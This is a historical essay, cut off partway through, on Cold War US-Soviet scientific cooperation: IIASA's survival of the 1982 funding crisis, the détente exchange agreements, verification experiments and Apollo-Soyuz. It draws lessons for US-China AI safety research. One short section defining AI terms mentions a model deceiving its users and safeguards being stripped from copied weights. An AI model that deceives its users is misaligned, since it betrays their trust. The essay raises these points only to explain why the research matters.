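# Cold War joint scientific institutions and their lessons for US-China AI safety research

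## Which joint scientific bodies did the Cold War rivals build, and how can their success be judged?

During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists met in private conferences, visited each other's laboratories, ran experiments together and staffed a common research institute, while their governments prepared for nuclear war. A "joint body" here means any standing arrangement in which scientists from rival states work on a shared technical task. Some were committees that met a few times a year, while others had buildings, budgets and employees. A few outlived the Soviet Union, and several collapsed after their first serious dispute.

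People look to these precedents now because the United States and China are competing for the lead in artificial intelligence (AI) while facing some of the same dangers from it. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites US-Soviet work on nuclear safety as evidence that rivals can cooperate even on matters close to their rivalry. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* proposes a jointly funded safety institute modeled on a Cold War institute near Vienna.

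### The political background

In the first years of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had no agreement on scientific contact. In medicine, for example, most dealings were informal, according to Becker Medical Library's *Comrades in Science*. An opening came in 1955, when the leaders of the two countries, Britain and France met in Geneva and discussed wider contacts. Western governments wanted programmes involving many countries. The Soviet government preferred to deal with one country at a time, and in January 1958 it signed an agreement with the United States on cultural, technical and educational exchanges. According to the National Academies' *U.S.–Soviet Scientific Cooperation in the Age of Confrontation*, Soviet officials wanted technology, while American officials cared more about exposing Soviet citizens to American culture and information. American officials often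 withheld approval of technical exchanges as a bargaining chip.

Détente, the easing of tension from about 1969 to 1979, brought far more cooperation. At the Moscow summit of 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences and a first agreement limiting strategic arms, even as the United States kept fighting Soviet-aligned North Vietnam. Henry Kissinger, who directed much of President Nixon's foreign policy, made science a centrepiece of the new relationship, and the governments concluded 11 agreements on science and technology. Kissinger also insisted on "linkage", the principle that every part of the relationship was connected to every other. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente* describes linkage as a bargaining tool for matters where the United States otherwise had little leverage. Linkage also put scientific cooperation at risk, because a programme started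 as a sign of good relations is an obvious thing to stop when relations go bad.

US-Soviet relations deteriorated at the end of December 1979, when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. On 2 January 1980 President Carter asked the Senate to postpone action on SALT II, the second strategic arms treaty, and recalled the American ambassador from Moscow, according to HISTORY.com's *U.S.-Russia detente ends* (2010). The administration then imposed economic sanctions and called for a boycott of the Moscow Olympics, according to *The Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan and the U.S. Response, 1978–1980*, by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The general exchanges agreement, due for renewal that year, lapsed because of the invasion, according to Phillips (1986) in *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow*.

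A second shock came on 13 December 1981, when the Polish Communist Party, under Soviet pressure, declared martial law and outlawed the Solidarity movement (Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, *President Reagan Discusses the crisis in Poland*). In response, on 29 December President Reagan suspended Soviet airline flights to the United States and licences for exporting computers and other high technology to the Soviet Union (Reagan Library, 1981). He also refused to renew the exchange agreements that were about to expire, including those on energy and on science and technology, and ordered a review of all the others.

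Relations recovered after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. In Geneva that November, Reagan and Gorbachev attended the signing of a new exchanges agreement. In their joint statement, they called for the widest practicable cooperation on fusion energy and promised to resume joint work on cancer (Reagan Library, 1985). The thaw lasted until the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991.

### What the two sides shared

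The joint bodies differ most in what each side had to contribute or expose, and meetings required the least. Twenty-two scientists attended the first Pugwash Conference, held in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957. Members of the movement's national groups still take part as individuals and not for any government, as British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?* explains. Diplomats now call this track-two dialogue, meaning talks between experts who hold no official negotiating role but often report to their governments. From January 1982, the American and Soviet academies of sciences held closed meetings on arms control in much the same spirit.

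Under an exchange agreement, scientists from two countries visit each other and run joint projects in named fields. These agreements require visas, money and some access to laboratories. The US and Soviet academies of sciences signed one in 1959, and their governments signed 11 more during the détente of the 1970s.

Joint measurement requires data, and sometimes access to places that a country would rather keep closed. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations that could detect underground nuclear tests (Console, 2025, *The GSE Story*). In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet teams measured the force of two nuclear explosions on site, one in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The purpose, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies'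 *Joint Verification Experiment*, was to let each side's experts check the accuracy of the measuring methods. Both efforts served verification, which is the use of technical methods to check that another party is doing what it agreed to do. The 1988 experiment was also a joint calibration, in which the two sides measured the same explosions together so that each could trust measurements the other later made on its own. It was a single event rather than a standing body, but it grew out of official talks and contributed to them.

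A shared institute needs common staff, a common budget and a director whom both sides accept. The main example is the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna. It was formally non-governmental, but its founding organisations had political and financial support from their governments (McDonald 1998, *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide*). IIASA's *Science Diplomacy* lists twelve founders, seven from the United States and its allies and five from the Soviet bloc.

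In international organisations, the rivals gave part of the work to a secretariat that neither controlled. The most interesting cases are the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox. Weapons laboratories began working together last, as the Cold War was ending. Scientists from Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore first visited the closed Soviet weapons cities in 1990 and 1991, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Science Collaboration*.

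| Body | Dates | Members | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash Conferences | From 1957 | Scientists as individuals | Discuss how to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction |
| Academies' arms control committees | From 1982 | US and Soviet academies of sciences | Hold closed talks on technical questions of security |
| Academy exchange programme | From 1959 | US and Soviet academies of sciences | Arrange research visits and workshops |
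| Détente agreements | From the early 1970s | US and Soviet governments | Run joint projects under 11 agreements |
| Group of Scientific Experts | 1976–1996 | Experts from 27 countries in the first four sessions | Design and try out a seismic network for a nuclear test ban |
| Joint Verification Experiment | 1988 | United States and Soviet Union | Compare ways of measuring the force of nuclear tests |
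| IIASA | From 1972 | Organisations from 12 countries | Study problems common to advanced economies, such as pollution |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | From 1957 | Member states, including both rivals | Promote peaceful nuclear energy and guard against its military use |
| Smallpox eradication | 1967–1980 (intensified programme) | World Health Organization member states, including both rivals | Eliminate the disease worldwide |
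| Weapons laboratory cooperation | First visits 1990–91 | US and Soviet, later Russian, laboratories | Work together, at first on fundamental science |

The ordering is only rough, because projects that required more commitment were not always more sensitive. IIASA's members committed staff and money for decades to research that involved no secrets, while the Joint Verification Experiment opened two highly secret sites for only a few months.

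### Three tests of success

The success of these bodies is hard to judge, partly because their sponsors wanted so many things from them. In 1977 a review panel of the US National Academy of Sciences listed the purposes of scientific exchange with the Soviet Union, including training young scientists, keeping watch on Soviet research, easing political tension and promoting trade. Almost any programme would achieve at least one purpose on such a list. After surveying more than 100 American participants, the panel valued the less tangible benefits above the scientific ones. American institutions evaluated the cooperation more than 25 times in the 1970s and early 1980s. The National Academies report that these evaluations included the stricter view that cultural benefits were real but should not be the sole justification for the cooperation.

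Better relations between the two countries are a poor measure of success, because politics seems to have affected the exchanges more than the reverse. *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* finds that the number of people exchanged lagged about two years behind political events. Détente began in 1969, yet the number of American participants in 1971 was the second lowest on record, and it rose substantially only in 1973. The National Academies hold that scientific contact "undoubtedly contributed" to the eventual unravelling of the Soviet Union, but the US academy ran the American side of the oldest programme, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could settle the claim. Three narrower tests are more useful.

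*Did the body keep working through a political crisis between its members?* A body is durable if it kept up its activity, and not only its name, through such a crisis. The Group of Scientific Experts clearly passes, since it held a session in Geneva in February 1980, about seven weeks after the invasion of Afghanistan. The academies' programme also survived, but it shrank. In February 1980 the US academy suspended joint workshops in protest at the internal exile of the physicist Andrei Sakharov, but it left individual visits to each scientist's conscience, and these continued. Their volume fell from 167 person-months a year in each direction in the mid-1970s to 50 in the early 1980s, which the National Academies attributed to budget cuts at the National Science Foundation. The Joint Verification Experiment and the laboratory visits began during the thaw, so the crises of 1979 to 1983 did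 not test them.

*Did it produce something that neither side could have produced alone?* The results from Semipalatinsk easily meet this test, because American scientists could not have placed instruments beside a Soviet nuclear explosion without Soviet consent. A workshop where each side presents work it has already published does not. A body is hollow if it exists on paper or meets regularly but produces little that either side uses. One of the 11 détente agreements covered science and technology in general and had 11 working groups of its own. Carey reports in *Science, Technology and Superpowers* that a few of these groups achieved respectable results, several had little to show, and some that started late lost their chance when the agreement ended. The American evaluations found that the most successful projects were narrow, with specific objectives, in fields where the two sides were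 about equally expert. These are American judgements, and Soviet scientists may have rated the same projects differently.

Joint scientific work can be judged by whether governments used the result. The Joint Verification Experiment has the strongest claim by this measure. A dispute over how to check compliance had held up ratification of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, a 1974 agreement limiting the size of underground nuclear tests. The two countries ratified it in 1990, after the experiment and further talks. The influence of private meetings is much harder to trace, because ideas passed to negotiators in conversation leave few documents. British Pugwash credits the movement's working groups with contributing to three arms control treaties, but this is the movement's own account. Governments also used exchanges to learn about the other side's science, which American evaluators counted as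 a considerable benefit.

The tests can conflict. A body may survive a crisis by avoiding anything that governments care about, but it is then unlikely to produce much that they will use.

### The AI terms

For AI, the closest counterpart to this shared technical work is safety research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) defines technical AI safety as research and development in computer science, engineering, mathematics or similar disciplines that aims to make AI systems safer. For instance, a researcher might study why a model deceives its users or develop a way to prevent this. Most concern centres on frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, for example by removing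 its safeguards. Weights can be copied like any other computer file, so giving a foreign partner access to them carries risks that a guided tour of a laboratory does not.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, including dangerous things such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The result depends heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out the model's full ability. A model that fails a task on the first attempt may succeed with a search tool and ten more tries. Two laboratories can therefore test the same model and report different abilities even if both are honest. Joint calibration is meant to resolve such disagreements.

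The work is also dual-use, meaning it can serve protective or civilian ends as well as harmful or military ones. Bucknall and colleagues point out that some safety techniques also improve models' general performance, and that evaluations for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers involve information that governments guard for national security. A partner in such tests could learn about the dangers themselves as well as the model.

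## How did a research institute shared by East and West survive the 1980s?

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) occupied a former imperial palace at Laxenburg, outside Vienna. American and Soviet researchers there had the same director and the same pay scale. Their field, systems analysis, uses mathematical models to study problems with many interacting parts, such as supplying a country's energy or managing a river. In 1982 the US government stopped funding the institute and the Soviet Union nearly left, but the institute kept working.

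Most of the written history of IIASA is told from the American point of view. McDonald, a former assistant to the first director, says he tells the American side because American documents were much easier to obtain. For the Soviet side, he relied largely on 1996 interviews with former negotiators. Leena Riska-Campbell's 600-page history of the negotiations also takes the American point of view, according to the online archive Monoskop.

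### Six years of talks

The idea for the institute came from President Johnson's White House in 1966. Johnson wanted to "build bridges" to the Soviet bloc, apparently hoping that contact would soften Soviet power or make its eventual break-up safer. A government committee first suggested a school where Eastern Europeans could learn Western management. Francis Bator, one of Johnson's advisers, proposed instead an institute for problems that every advanced economy has, such as running hospitals, air traffic and large factories. Secretary of State Dean Rusk held up the plan for months because he feared it would undercut the American refusal to recognise East Germany. That December Johnson asked McGeorge Bundy, his former national security adviser and by then president of the Ford Foundation, to explore the proposal.

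Bundy's Soviet counterpart was Jermen Gvishiani, a senior science official and the son-in-law of the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin. Johnson and Kosygin spoke briefly about the institute at their 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, and Kosygin went home convinced that Johnson was sincere. Solly Zuckerman, the British government's chief scientific adviser, chaired the planning. When Bundy circulated a report on his first tour of European capitals, he left out bridge-building and argued only from the merits of the research. McDonald doubts that either bridge-building or the research would have been enough motive alone.

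Politics interrupted the talks but did not end them. In June 1968 the Soviets, Poles and East Germans withdrew at the last moment from a planning conference at the University of Sussex, citing tension over Berlin. Gvishiani later said the real difficulty was the presence of a West German team while East Germany's place was still unsettled. Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia in August, but by October Gvishiani was in Rome discussing the institute with Zuckerman.

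At a meeting in Moscow in July 1969, Bundy and Gvishiani agreed orally that a Soviet would chair the council and an American would be director. By then Richard Nixon was president. Howard Raiffa recalled in an account published by IIASA that Bundy and Henry Kissinger thought it would embarrass a Republican administration to have a Democrat represent it. Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, therefore took over the negotiations. Raiffa, a Harvard specialist in decision-making, was the only member of Bundy's team to join Handler's. A colleague of Handler's later said that nobody had told Handler about the oral agreement, although his team expected the posts to be divided that way.

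Representatives of the twelve founding organisations met in London on 3 and 4 October 1972 to create the institute. Tibor Vasko, who signed the charter for Czechoslovakia, told IIASA that he did so "in a hurry in the corridor". He said the signing was symbolic because the members still had to add an annex on payments in local currencies.

### Why the design took the shape it did

IIASA's members were academies and similar bodies, not governments. Rusk had worried about West Germany's opposition to full and equal East German participation in international institutions, but this way a scientific organisation from each country could sit on the same council without either government recognising the other. The arrangement also kept the Soviet Foreign Ministry mostly uninvolved. Even so, at a "completely informal and unofficial" meeting in London in 1970, all four negotiators confirmed for the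 record that they had authority to negotiate for their governments.

The two superpowers agreed to pay $1 million each, or a third of a planned annual budget of $3 million. The ten other founding members would split the last third, paying about $100,000 each. Negotiators also considered charging by ability to pay, but even East Germany and Poland, which could have expected to gain from such a formula, preferred the simpler one. Equal payment was a considerable concession by Moscow, which paid about half as much as the United States in most international organisations.

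The division of the top posts suited both sides. Soviet negotiators wanted a strong council, which Gvishiani chaired until 1986, and the Americans wanted a director with freedom to act, a post Raiffa was the first to hold. The Soviets had also asked for national hiring quotas, but they eventually let the director choose research leaders freely, partly, McDonald believes, because Gvishiani had come to trust Raiffa. Under the voting rule agreed in 1971, a council decision needed the support of three-quarters of the twelve founding members. Any four could therefore block a decision, so the seven Western founders and the five Eastern ones each had a veto as a group. The council seldom needed the rule because it decided nearly everything by consensus.

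Sharing power was awkward day to day. Raiffa's Soviet deputy, Aleksandr Letov, had to countersign every cheque, and he was often in Moscow. With Bundy's help, Raiffa got a discretionary fund from the Ford Foundation and periodically asked the council to refill it, which it always did. Recruiting took about six months of argument. The Soviet member organisation submitted lists of candidates and could offer more names if Raiffa wanted none of them. By the end of Raiffa's three-year term, Soviet recruiting no longer depended on a restricted list.

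The Soviets preferred Austria for its neutrality, low living costs and tax concessions. American negotiators argued for London or Paris, and American academics ranked Vienna very low when Bundy's team asked them where they would be willing to work. France also wanted the institute, but its early offers were impractical. Raiffa recalled asking whether the institute could install blackboards, computers and a library, and being told that everything had to stay as it was. France would also have needed a formal agreement between governments to match Austria's tax privileges, and the United States and West Germany refused to sign one that included East Germany. The decision to keep governments out of the membership therefore also helped to settle the location.

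IIASA did no classified work, and the negotiators agreed very early to avoid strategic subjects. Raiffa took openness further than the rules required. He kept no confidential files and never locked his office. He also tolerated staff whom colleagues suspected of working for intelligence services, which dismayed American officials. Eastern members and the Japanese had wanted national organisations to approve publications in advance, but the institute instead printed a disclaimer that the views were the authors' own.

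IIASA chose its subjects cautiously. Soviet negotiators preferred work on mathematical methods, while Western ones thought the institute would be worthless without practical applications. Raiffa asked for suggestions in each capital and found no project that everyone supported, so he assembled a portfolio with something for each member, including energy, water and ecology. He favoured long-range problems because he believed governments would interfere less with them. If they did interfere, the staff could switch to methodology for a while. In 1974 the council rejected even a summer exercise on the economics of deep-sea mining, because diplomats were then negotiating the Law of the Sea. The next year IIASA turned down an American defence firm's proposal to model strategic interaction between the superpowers.

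The institute grew within these limits. Organisations from five more countries joined between 1973 and 1977, and the staff rose from about 50 in 1974 to about 100 in 1980. Its annual budget was around $10 million by the early 1980s.

### The crisis of 1981–82

The Reagan administration first moved against IIASA by proposing a 1982 budget that halved the money for international programmes at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid the American dues. NSF officials responded by dropping IIASA entirely, citing other priorities, a lack of Soviet reciprocity and poor research. The last complaint is hard to reconcile with the outside reviews that the NSF had commissioned in 1976 and 1979, which found both weak and good projects but led to further support. Congress restored the money.

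In 1981 the British magazine *Now!* alleged that Arkady Belozerov, the Soviet official in charge of IIASA's external relations, was involved in espionage related to North Sea oil exploration. Belozerov denied it but resigned immediately and went home, citing the damage the allegation alone could do. The administration cut the funds again in its 1983 budget, this time also citing national security. Congress rejected the other arguments a second time. It deferred to the president on security, but said it was not clear that "current facts support the hypothesis of a security concern". Frank Press, the new president of the National Academy of Sciences, told the White House that the academy had reviewed classified documents and still thought it should stay in IIASA.

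On 20 March 1982, Reagan signed a letter giving the White House's final answer to the Austrian chancellor, Bruno Kreisky. The letter is now in the Reagan Library's *International Institute for Applied System Analysis* file. Reagan mentioned limited funds but said the problems went further. In his view, the Soviets and Eastern Europeans were using IIASA to reach Western scientists, techniques and data banks beyond what Washington would normally approve, and were giving nothing comparable in return. He also raised the espionage case and the repression in Poland. The academy gave notice that it would leave at the end of the year.

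IIASA's American supporters had already begun to prepare, forming a planning group in December 1981 under Charles Maechling, a lawyer who had helped negotiate the charter. They obtained the administration's promise not to obstruct a private replacement. Raiffa approached the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, an independent learned society in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which took over the American membership on 1 January 1983. It raised $1.15 million from foundations and companies for that year, or 57 percent of its dues. The Soviet member paid $1.92 million, the same as in 1982. Donella Meadows, a systems scientist who campaigned against the decision in print, put the cancelled American allocation higher, at $2.3 million.

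Britain left too, and Meadows blamed Reagan for persuading Margaret Thatcher. The Royal Society, the British member, cited the American withdrawal and a "lack of intellectual merit" in the research plan, but later retracted the second reason. Another British body, the Fellowship of Engineering, was willing to replace it but could not find the money. Britain and the United States both had non-governmental members, so either government could stop paying without ending the membership, but only the United States had large private foundations ready to fill the gap.

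The Soviet Union almost left too. Kosygin, the institute's protector, had died in 1980, and Soviet officials saw little reason to pay if the United States did not. According to McDonald, senior officials had already decided to withdraw when Gvishiani rallied party officials to lobby his new superior, Guri Marchuk. Marchuk then won over Yuri Andropov, the KGB chief who would become Soviet leader that November. IIASA probably could not have lasted long if both superpowers' governments had stopped supporting it, so its survival depended heavily on Gvishiani and his connections.

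The other members were patient. The Soviet organisation kept paying its 1982 amount, though not the later increases. The American organisation always paid well short of what it owed, and by 1987 it was paying about half, so the council revised the contribution schedule accordingly. Most Eastern European members had meanwhile made matching cuts in their hard-currency payments.

US government funding returned slowly. In 1984 Secretary of State George Shultz allowed grants for individual projects, subject to review. The first proposal, for $500,000, went to the NSF in October 1985, and the National Security Council (NSC) rejected it in March 1987. Later proposals succeeded, and NSF support reached $845,000 in the 1989 fiscal year, but each review took more than a year. In 1989 the American Academy warned that it would resign unless the government resumed full support for the dues. By then the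 Cold War was ending, and President George H. W. Bush wanted research on climate change, which IIASA could provide. That December, Bush decided that the institute merited American support, according to an NSF award summary on the grants database Grantome. Full US funding resumed in 1992, and the National Academies took back the American membership in 2003, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*.

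### Was espionage a major problem?

IIASA now has a reputation as a refuge from politics. According to IIASA, American and Chinese researchers writing in *Nature* have cited it as a "safe zone" for science. Anthony De Luca-Baratta argued in *The National Interest* in 2024 that espionage and theft never became major problems at IIASA because it did only non-secret research, and he expects the same of a joint AI institute.

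The public evidence is not enough to establish how much spying there was. Some people told McDonald that the classified record fully justified the American withdrawal, while others called that record an embarrassment to US intelligence. He thinks suspected Soviet and Eastern European agents on the staff were probably there more to watch their own compatriots than to spy on the West. The one well-known allegation concerned North Sea oil and had nothing to do with IIASA's files. A ban on secret work leaves little to steal from an institute, but it cannot stop someone from using a job there as cover for spying elsewhere.

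Suspicion of espionage helped to keep US government money away from the institute for years, so De Luca-Baratta's claim is wrong if it means that espionage did the institute no serious harm. In March 1986 Donald Fortier of the NSC staff told Shultz that Reagan had ended the funding because of the hostile intelligence threat and concerns about reciprocity. He added that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was still worried, and asked to see any new grant proposal before approval. But the spy case was probably not decisive by itself. The NSF had given no security reason for its first cut, and the crackdown in Poland would have made a joint institute unpopular in Washington anyway.

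The declassified papers also show that officials worried about more than stolen secrets. In April 1986 the State Department prepared a letter, now in the Reagan Library file, summarising an intelligence assessment of the research that the NSF wanted to fund. The assessment warned that Soviet scientists could gain access to advanced American technical information and to supercomputers, and that the proposed modelling might have military uses. It concluded that the way IIASA was organised made it impossible to deny them this access. It listed one possible benefit for the United States, in theoretical mathematics, where Soviet scientists were strong.

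These fears had some basis. In 1970 Soviet negotiators had given Handler a confidential paper hinting that they might join only if the institute was exempt from the American embargo on computer exports. Handler's team ignored the hint, and the Soviets did not pursue it. The council later kept IIASA's own computers behind the state of the art to discourage spying, but from 1973 its scientists could use a supercomputer in Frankfurt over a data link. Openness protected IIASA against theft, but it did not stop visitors from legitimately learning something useful and taking that knowledge home, which may well be the harder problem for dual-use research.

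### What was the research worth?

Scientists from the two blocs worked closely together. The American demographer James Vaupel and the Russian mathematician Anatoli Yashin met at IIASA in 1981 and wrote at least thirteen joint papers there. At a 1983 conference, Soviet scholars began to publicly discuss the economic theories of Nikolai Kondratieff, which Stalin had condemned. An early study of insect outbreaks in North American forests brought together ecologists and leading mathematicians and influenced later thinking about how to manage natural resources.

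Soviet staff had less freedom than their colleagues. Some later recalled handing over half or more of their salaries to the Soviet embassy, and one believed his flat was bugged. Friendships at Laxenburg also did little to change policy. McDonald finds little evidence that the understanding individuals gained there systematically reached policymakers in any member country. Zuckerman was harsher, writing in his 1988 autobiography that there was "little to boast about" so far in East-West understanding.

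The biggest project of the first decade was a study of world energy, begun in 1973 under the German physicist Wolf Häfele and published in 1981 as *Energy in a Finite World*. It divided the world into seven regions and projected energy supply and demand to 2030, with a large role for nuclear power. Unusually, it combined Eastern and Western data in one model. Soviet energy statistics were secret, so the team made its own estimates. Colleagues from East Germany and Czechoslovakia took these to Moscow, where Soviet experts told them which ones looked unrealistic. The team then revised the numbers and tried again.

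In 1984 Bill Keepin, who had worked at IIASA, and the sociologist Brian Wynne published a damaging critique of the study in *Nature*. They found that the computer models added very little. The projections largely reproduced the analysts' own assumptions, and small changes in assumed costs could produce a very different mix of fuels. Keepin and Wynne blamed inadequate peer review. The Soviet figures made checking harder still, because even the team had never seen the data behind them. McDonald lists the energy programme among the institute's praised achievements, though he co-wrote one of the study's two volumes. The study shows that East and West could produce a large joint work, but it is weak evidence that the work was reliable.

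IIASA's acid rain model, RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation), has a much better claim to success. Sulphur from one country's power stations can damage lakes and forests in another, so no European country could solve the problem alone. RAINS estimated each country's emissions from its energy use and pollution controls, calculated where the wind would carry the sulphur, and compared the amount falling in each area with what the soil and water there could tolerate. It also estimated what different cuts would cost. Negotiators could then use the model to find which reductions, in which countries, would protect the most land for a given sum.

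Besides IIASA's own work, RAINS drew on a European network that had been monitoring air pollution across the Iron Curtain since 1977. According to McDonald, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe has used the model since 1986 as the main scientific support for negotiations under the 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution. The model helped negotiators set different sulphur limits for different countries in a 1994 agreement under that convention. Of all IIASA's Cold War work, RAINS is the clearest case of governments using the result. One likely reason is that it answered a narrow question negotiators were already asking, whereas the energy study was an attempt to foresee fifty years of world development.

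The US government missed a chance to support this work. In October 1985 IIASA's director, Thomas Lee, asked the NSF for $500,000 a year for research on six topics, including acid rain. The NSF's draft award in the Reagan Library file lists the other five topics but not acid rain. The NSC rejected the whole grant in 1987, when European negotiators were already using RAINS.

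## Why did most government exchange programmes shrink after 1979?

The United States cut activity under the US-Soviet exchange agreements of 1972–74 to punish Soviet actions in Afghanistan and Poland. By early 1984 activity had fallen to less than a fifth of its 1979 level, according to a State Department paper in the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements* file. Governments had signed the agreements and government agencies ran the programmes, so, unlike IIASA, they had no private academy to take over. Some of the programmes had also produced few results by then, which meant the United States lost little by cutting them.

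### How the agreements worked

Earlier exchanges had mostly let scientists visit each other, but the new agreements were supposed to have them work together on common problems. The first four, signed at the Moscow summit in May 1972, covered science and technology, the environment, health and space. By 1974 there were also agreements on atomic energy, agriculture, transport, the oceans, energy, housing and artificial hearts. Nixon told Congress that cooperation would give both countries "a steadily growing vested interest" in good relations.

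The most detailed early account comes from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress. Under the science and technology agreement, a joint commission of officials met at least once a year, alternately in Washington and Moscow. In July 1972 the two sides picked six broad fields, including energy, water resources and the use of computers in management. A joint working group in each field compared current research and proposed topics, 54 in all. The commission chose 28 of them in March 1973 and added 16 more in new fields such as forestry that November. GAO pointed out that these 44 "projects" were still only topics of common interest that the commission hoped would become research.

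Few of the programme's projects started quickly. By December 1973 only nine project meetings had been held, and at least five were about just two projects. About 150 people attended working-group meetings that year, according to *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*, but three years after the signing only one American scientist had begun research in the Soviet Union under the programme.

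Correspondence was slow. On 21 May 1973 the US Bureau of Reclamation wrote to its Soviet counterpart to arrange an exchange of information on water. The reply reached the American embassy three months later, and the bureau did not have a translation until 30 September. The Soviet side then proposed to send 22 people in late October and hand over its information during the visit. The bureau wanted the information first and postponed the trip.

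Funding was another weakness. Apart from the space project, the agreements had no funds of their own, so American agencies paid for joint work out of budgets meant for other things. The Soviet Union was short of foreign currency and wanted the host country to pay visitors' expenses, which some American agencies had no clear legal authority to do. One university project on chemical catalysis had a $50,000 grant, but its coordinator could not find a qualified American who spoke Russian and was willing to take part. He thought preparing people for the work would cost another $50,000.

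Work under the environmental agreement was spread even more thinly, with 17 working groups discussing 109 topics by November 1973. The wildlife and permafrost groups could not agree which of them should study polar bears. The most concrete work was in air pollution and earthquake prediction, where by June 1974 Americans had taken instruments to the Soviet Union to compare them with Soviet ones. American officials did not expect large benefits from the agreement for at least five years, and some seem to have valued the contacts more than the science.

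Both governments also limited their cooperation. The United States deliberately kept computer projects slow and offered theory rather than hardware or software, so that technology would not flow only one way. It refused a Soviet request to visit the Grand Coulee Dam because Soviet officials had refused Americans a visit to a comparable dam three times. The Soviets then got a two-day tour by approaching an American company with equipment at Grand Coulee, so Washington could no longer use access to the dam as leverage.

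The science and technology agreement was due to expire in May 1977. Less than two months before, Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, asked the National Academy of Sciences to evaluate the agreement's benefits and advise on the form of a renewal, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the US/USSR Agreement on Cooperation in the Fields of Science* (1977). Science News' *U.S.-USSR Scientific Agreement Renewed* (1977) reported the renewal in mid-July.

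Cooperation seems to have improved in its last years. At a congressional hearing in January 1980, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange* (1980), Press said that younger and abler Soviet scientists had begun to take part. He estimated that Soviet work on nuclear fusion had saved the United States about $10 million and up to two years of experiments, and that Soviet methods for treating waste water would have cost $55 million to develop at home. His administration had run the programme for three years, which might have biased these estimates, but he was there to explain why it was cutting the programme, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Some of the shrinkage began before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Press said that Washington had already dropped joint work on solar and thermal energy because the Soviets had not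 supplied promised energy data.

### Apollo-Soyuz

While the other projects fell behind, the joint space flight kept to its schedule. On 17 July 1975, an American Apollo spacecraft carrying three astronauts docked in orbit with a Soviet Soyuz carrying two cosmonauts. The two craft had different docking equipment and cabin air, and engineers had to solve both problems before anyone could cross between them.

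Earlier docking systems generally had a probe on one craft and a cone on the other, so two craft with the same half could not join. Engineers tried several designs with cones or four petals before settling on three outward-facing petals set 120 degrees apart, according to CosmoQuest's *This Week in Rocket History* (2021). Both craft carried the same kind of mechanism, and either could be the active one, which extended its ring to catch the other. Vladimir Syromyatnikov led the work on the Soviet side, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Development of the ASTP project*.

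Each country built its own mechanism. They had to agree on specifications for the parts that would meet, but neither had to explain how the rest of its spacecraft worked. GAO noted that the project's design limited technology transfer. Even so, the Soviets disclosed some previously confidential information, including details of an accident that had killed three cosmonauts.

Cabin air was a harder problem for the crews. Apollo used low-pressure oxygen, while Soyuz normally held something close to sea-level air. A cosmonaut who went straight from Soyuz into Apollo could have suffered decompression sickness, like a diver surfacing too fast. NASA therefore built a docking module to serve as an airlock, a cylinder about five feet wide and ten feet long with a hatch at each end. The Soviets also altered the atmosphere in Soyuz to narrow the difference. After docking, the astronauts Thomas Stafford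 and Deke Slayton entered the module and began adjusting its pressure, according to Spaceline's *Apollo-Soyuz Test Project Fact Sheet*. The craft stayed together for nearly two days while the crews carried out five joint experiments, according to NASA.

NASA expected to spend $250 million, including $49.9 million on the docking module and its docking system. It also used a spare Apollo spacecraft and a rocket worth $100 million. The Soviet Union did not publish its budget. NASA argued that the Soviets had matched the cost of the module by preparing a second Soyuz as a backup. GAO was not persuaded, because the Soviets could use the backup on a later flight.

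GAO thought other programmes could learn from how the project worked. The project had one precise goal and enough money. If either side missed a task, the other could not finish, so both had a strong reason to keep up. The two sides approved agendas and minutes in writing for every meeting and settled many problems in regular telephone calls.

The mission did less for future cooperation. NASA had presented it as a step towards rescuing each other's crews, but GAO doubted this because the next American spacecraft, the Space Shuttle, would not usually carry a docking module, and the Soviets would need about ten days to prepare a rescue launch. The two countries had agreed on no further joint flights. According to theLogBook's *Apollo-Soyuz*, plans for a second mission fell through because budgets were tight and NASA had to convert its launch facilities for the Shuttle, and American and Russian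 craft did not dock again for 20 years. The docking design had a more lasting influence, and Hackaday's *The Apollo Soyuz Legacy Lives On Fifty Years Later* (2025) links it to the Shuttle's visits to the Russian space station Mir in the 1990s. Apollo-Soyuz clearly produced something that neither country could have produced alone, but it left no working programme, so it cannot show how one would have fared in a crisis.

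### The cuts after Afghanistan and Poland

On 7 January 1980, less than two weeks after the invasion of Afghanistan, the Carter administration postponed high-level meetings on agriculture, housing and health. It also held back a component that American engineers had built for an experimental power plant near Moscow and had planned to ship that month. The component was a channel for generating electricity from very hot gas in a magnetic field.

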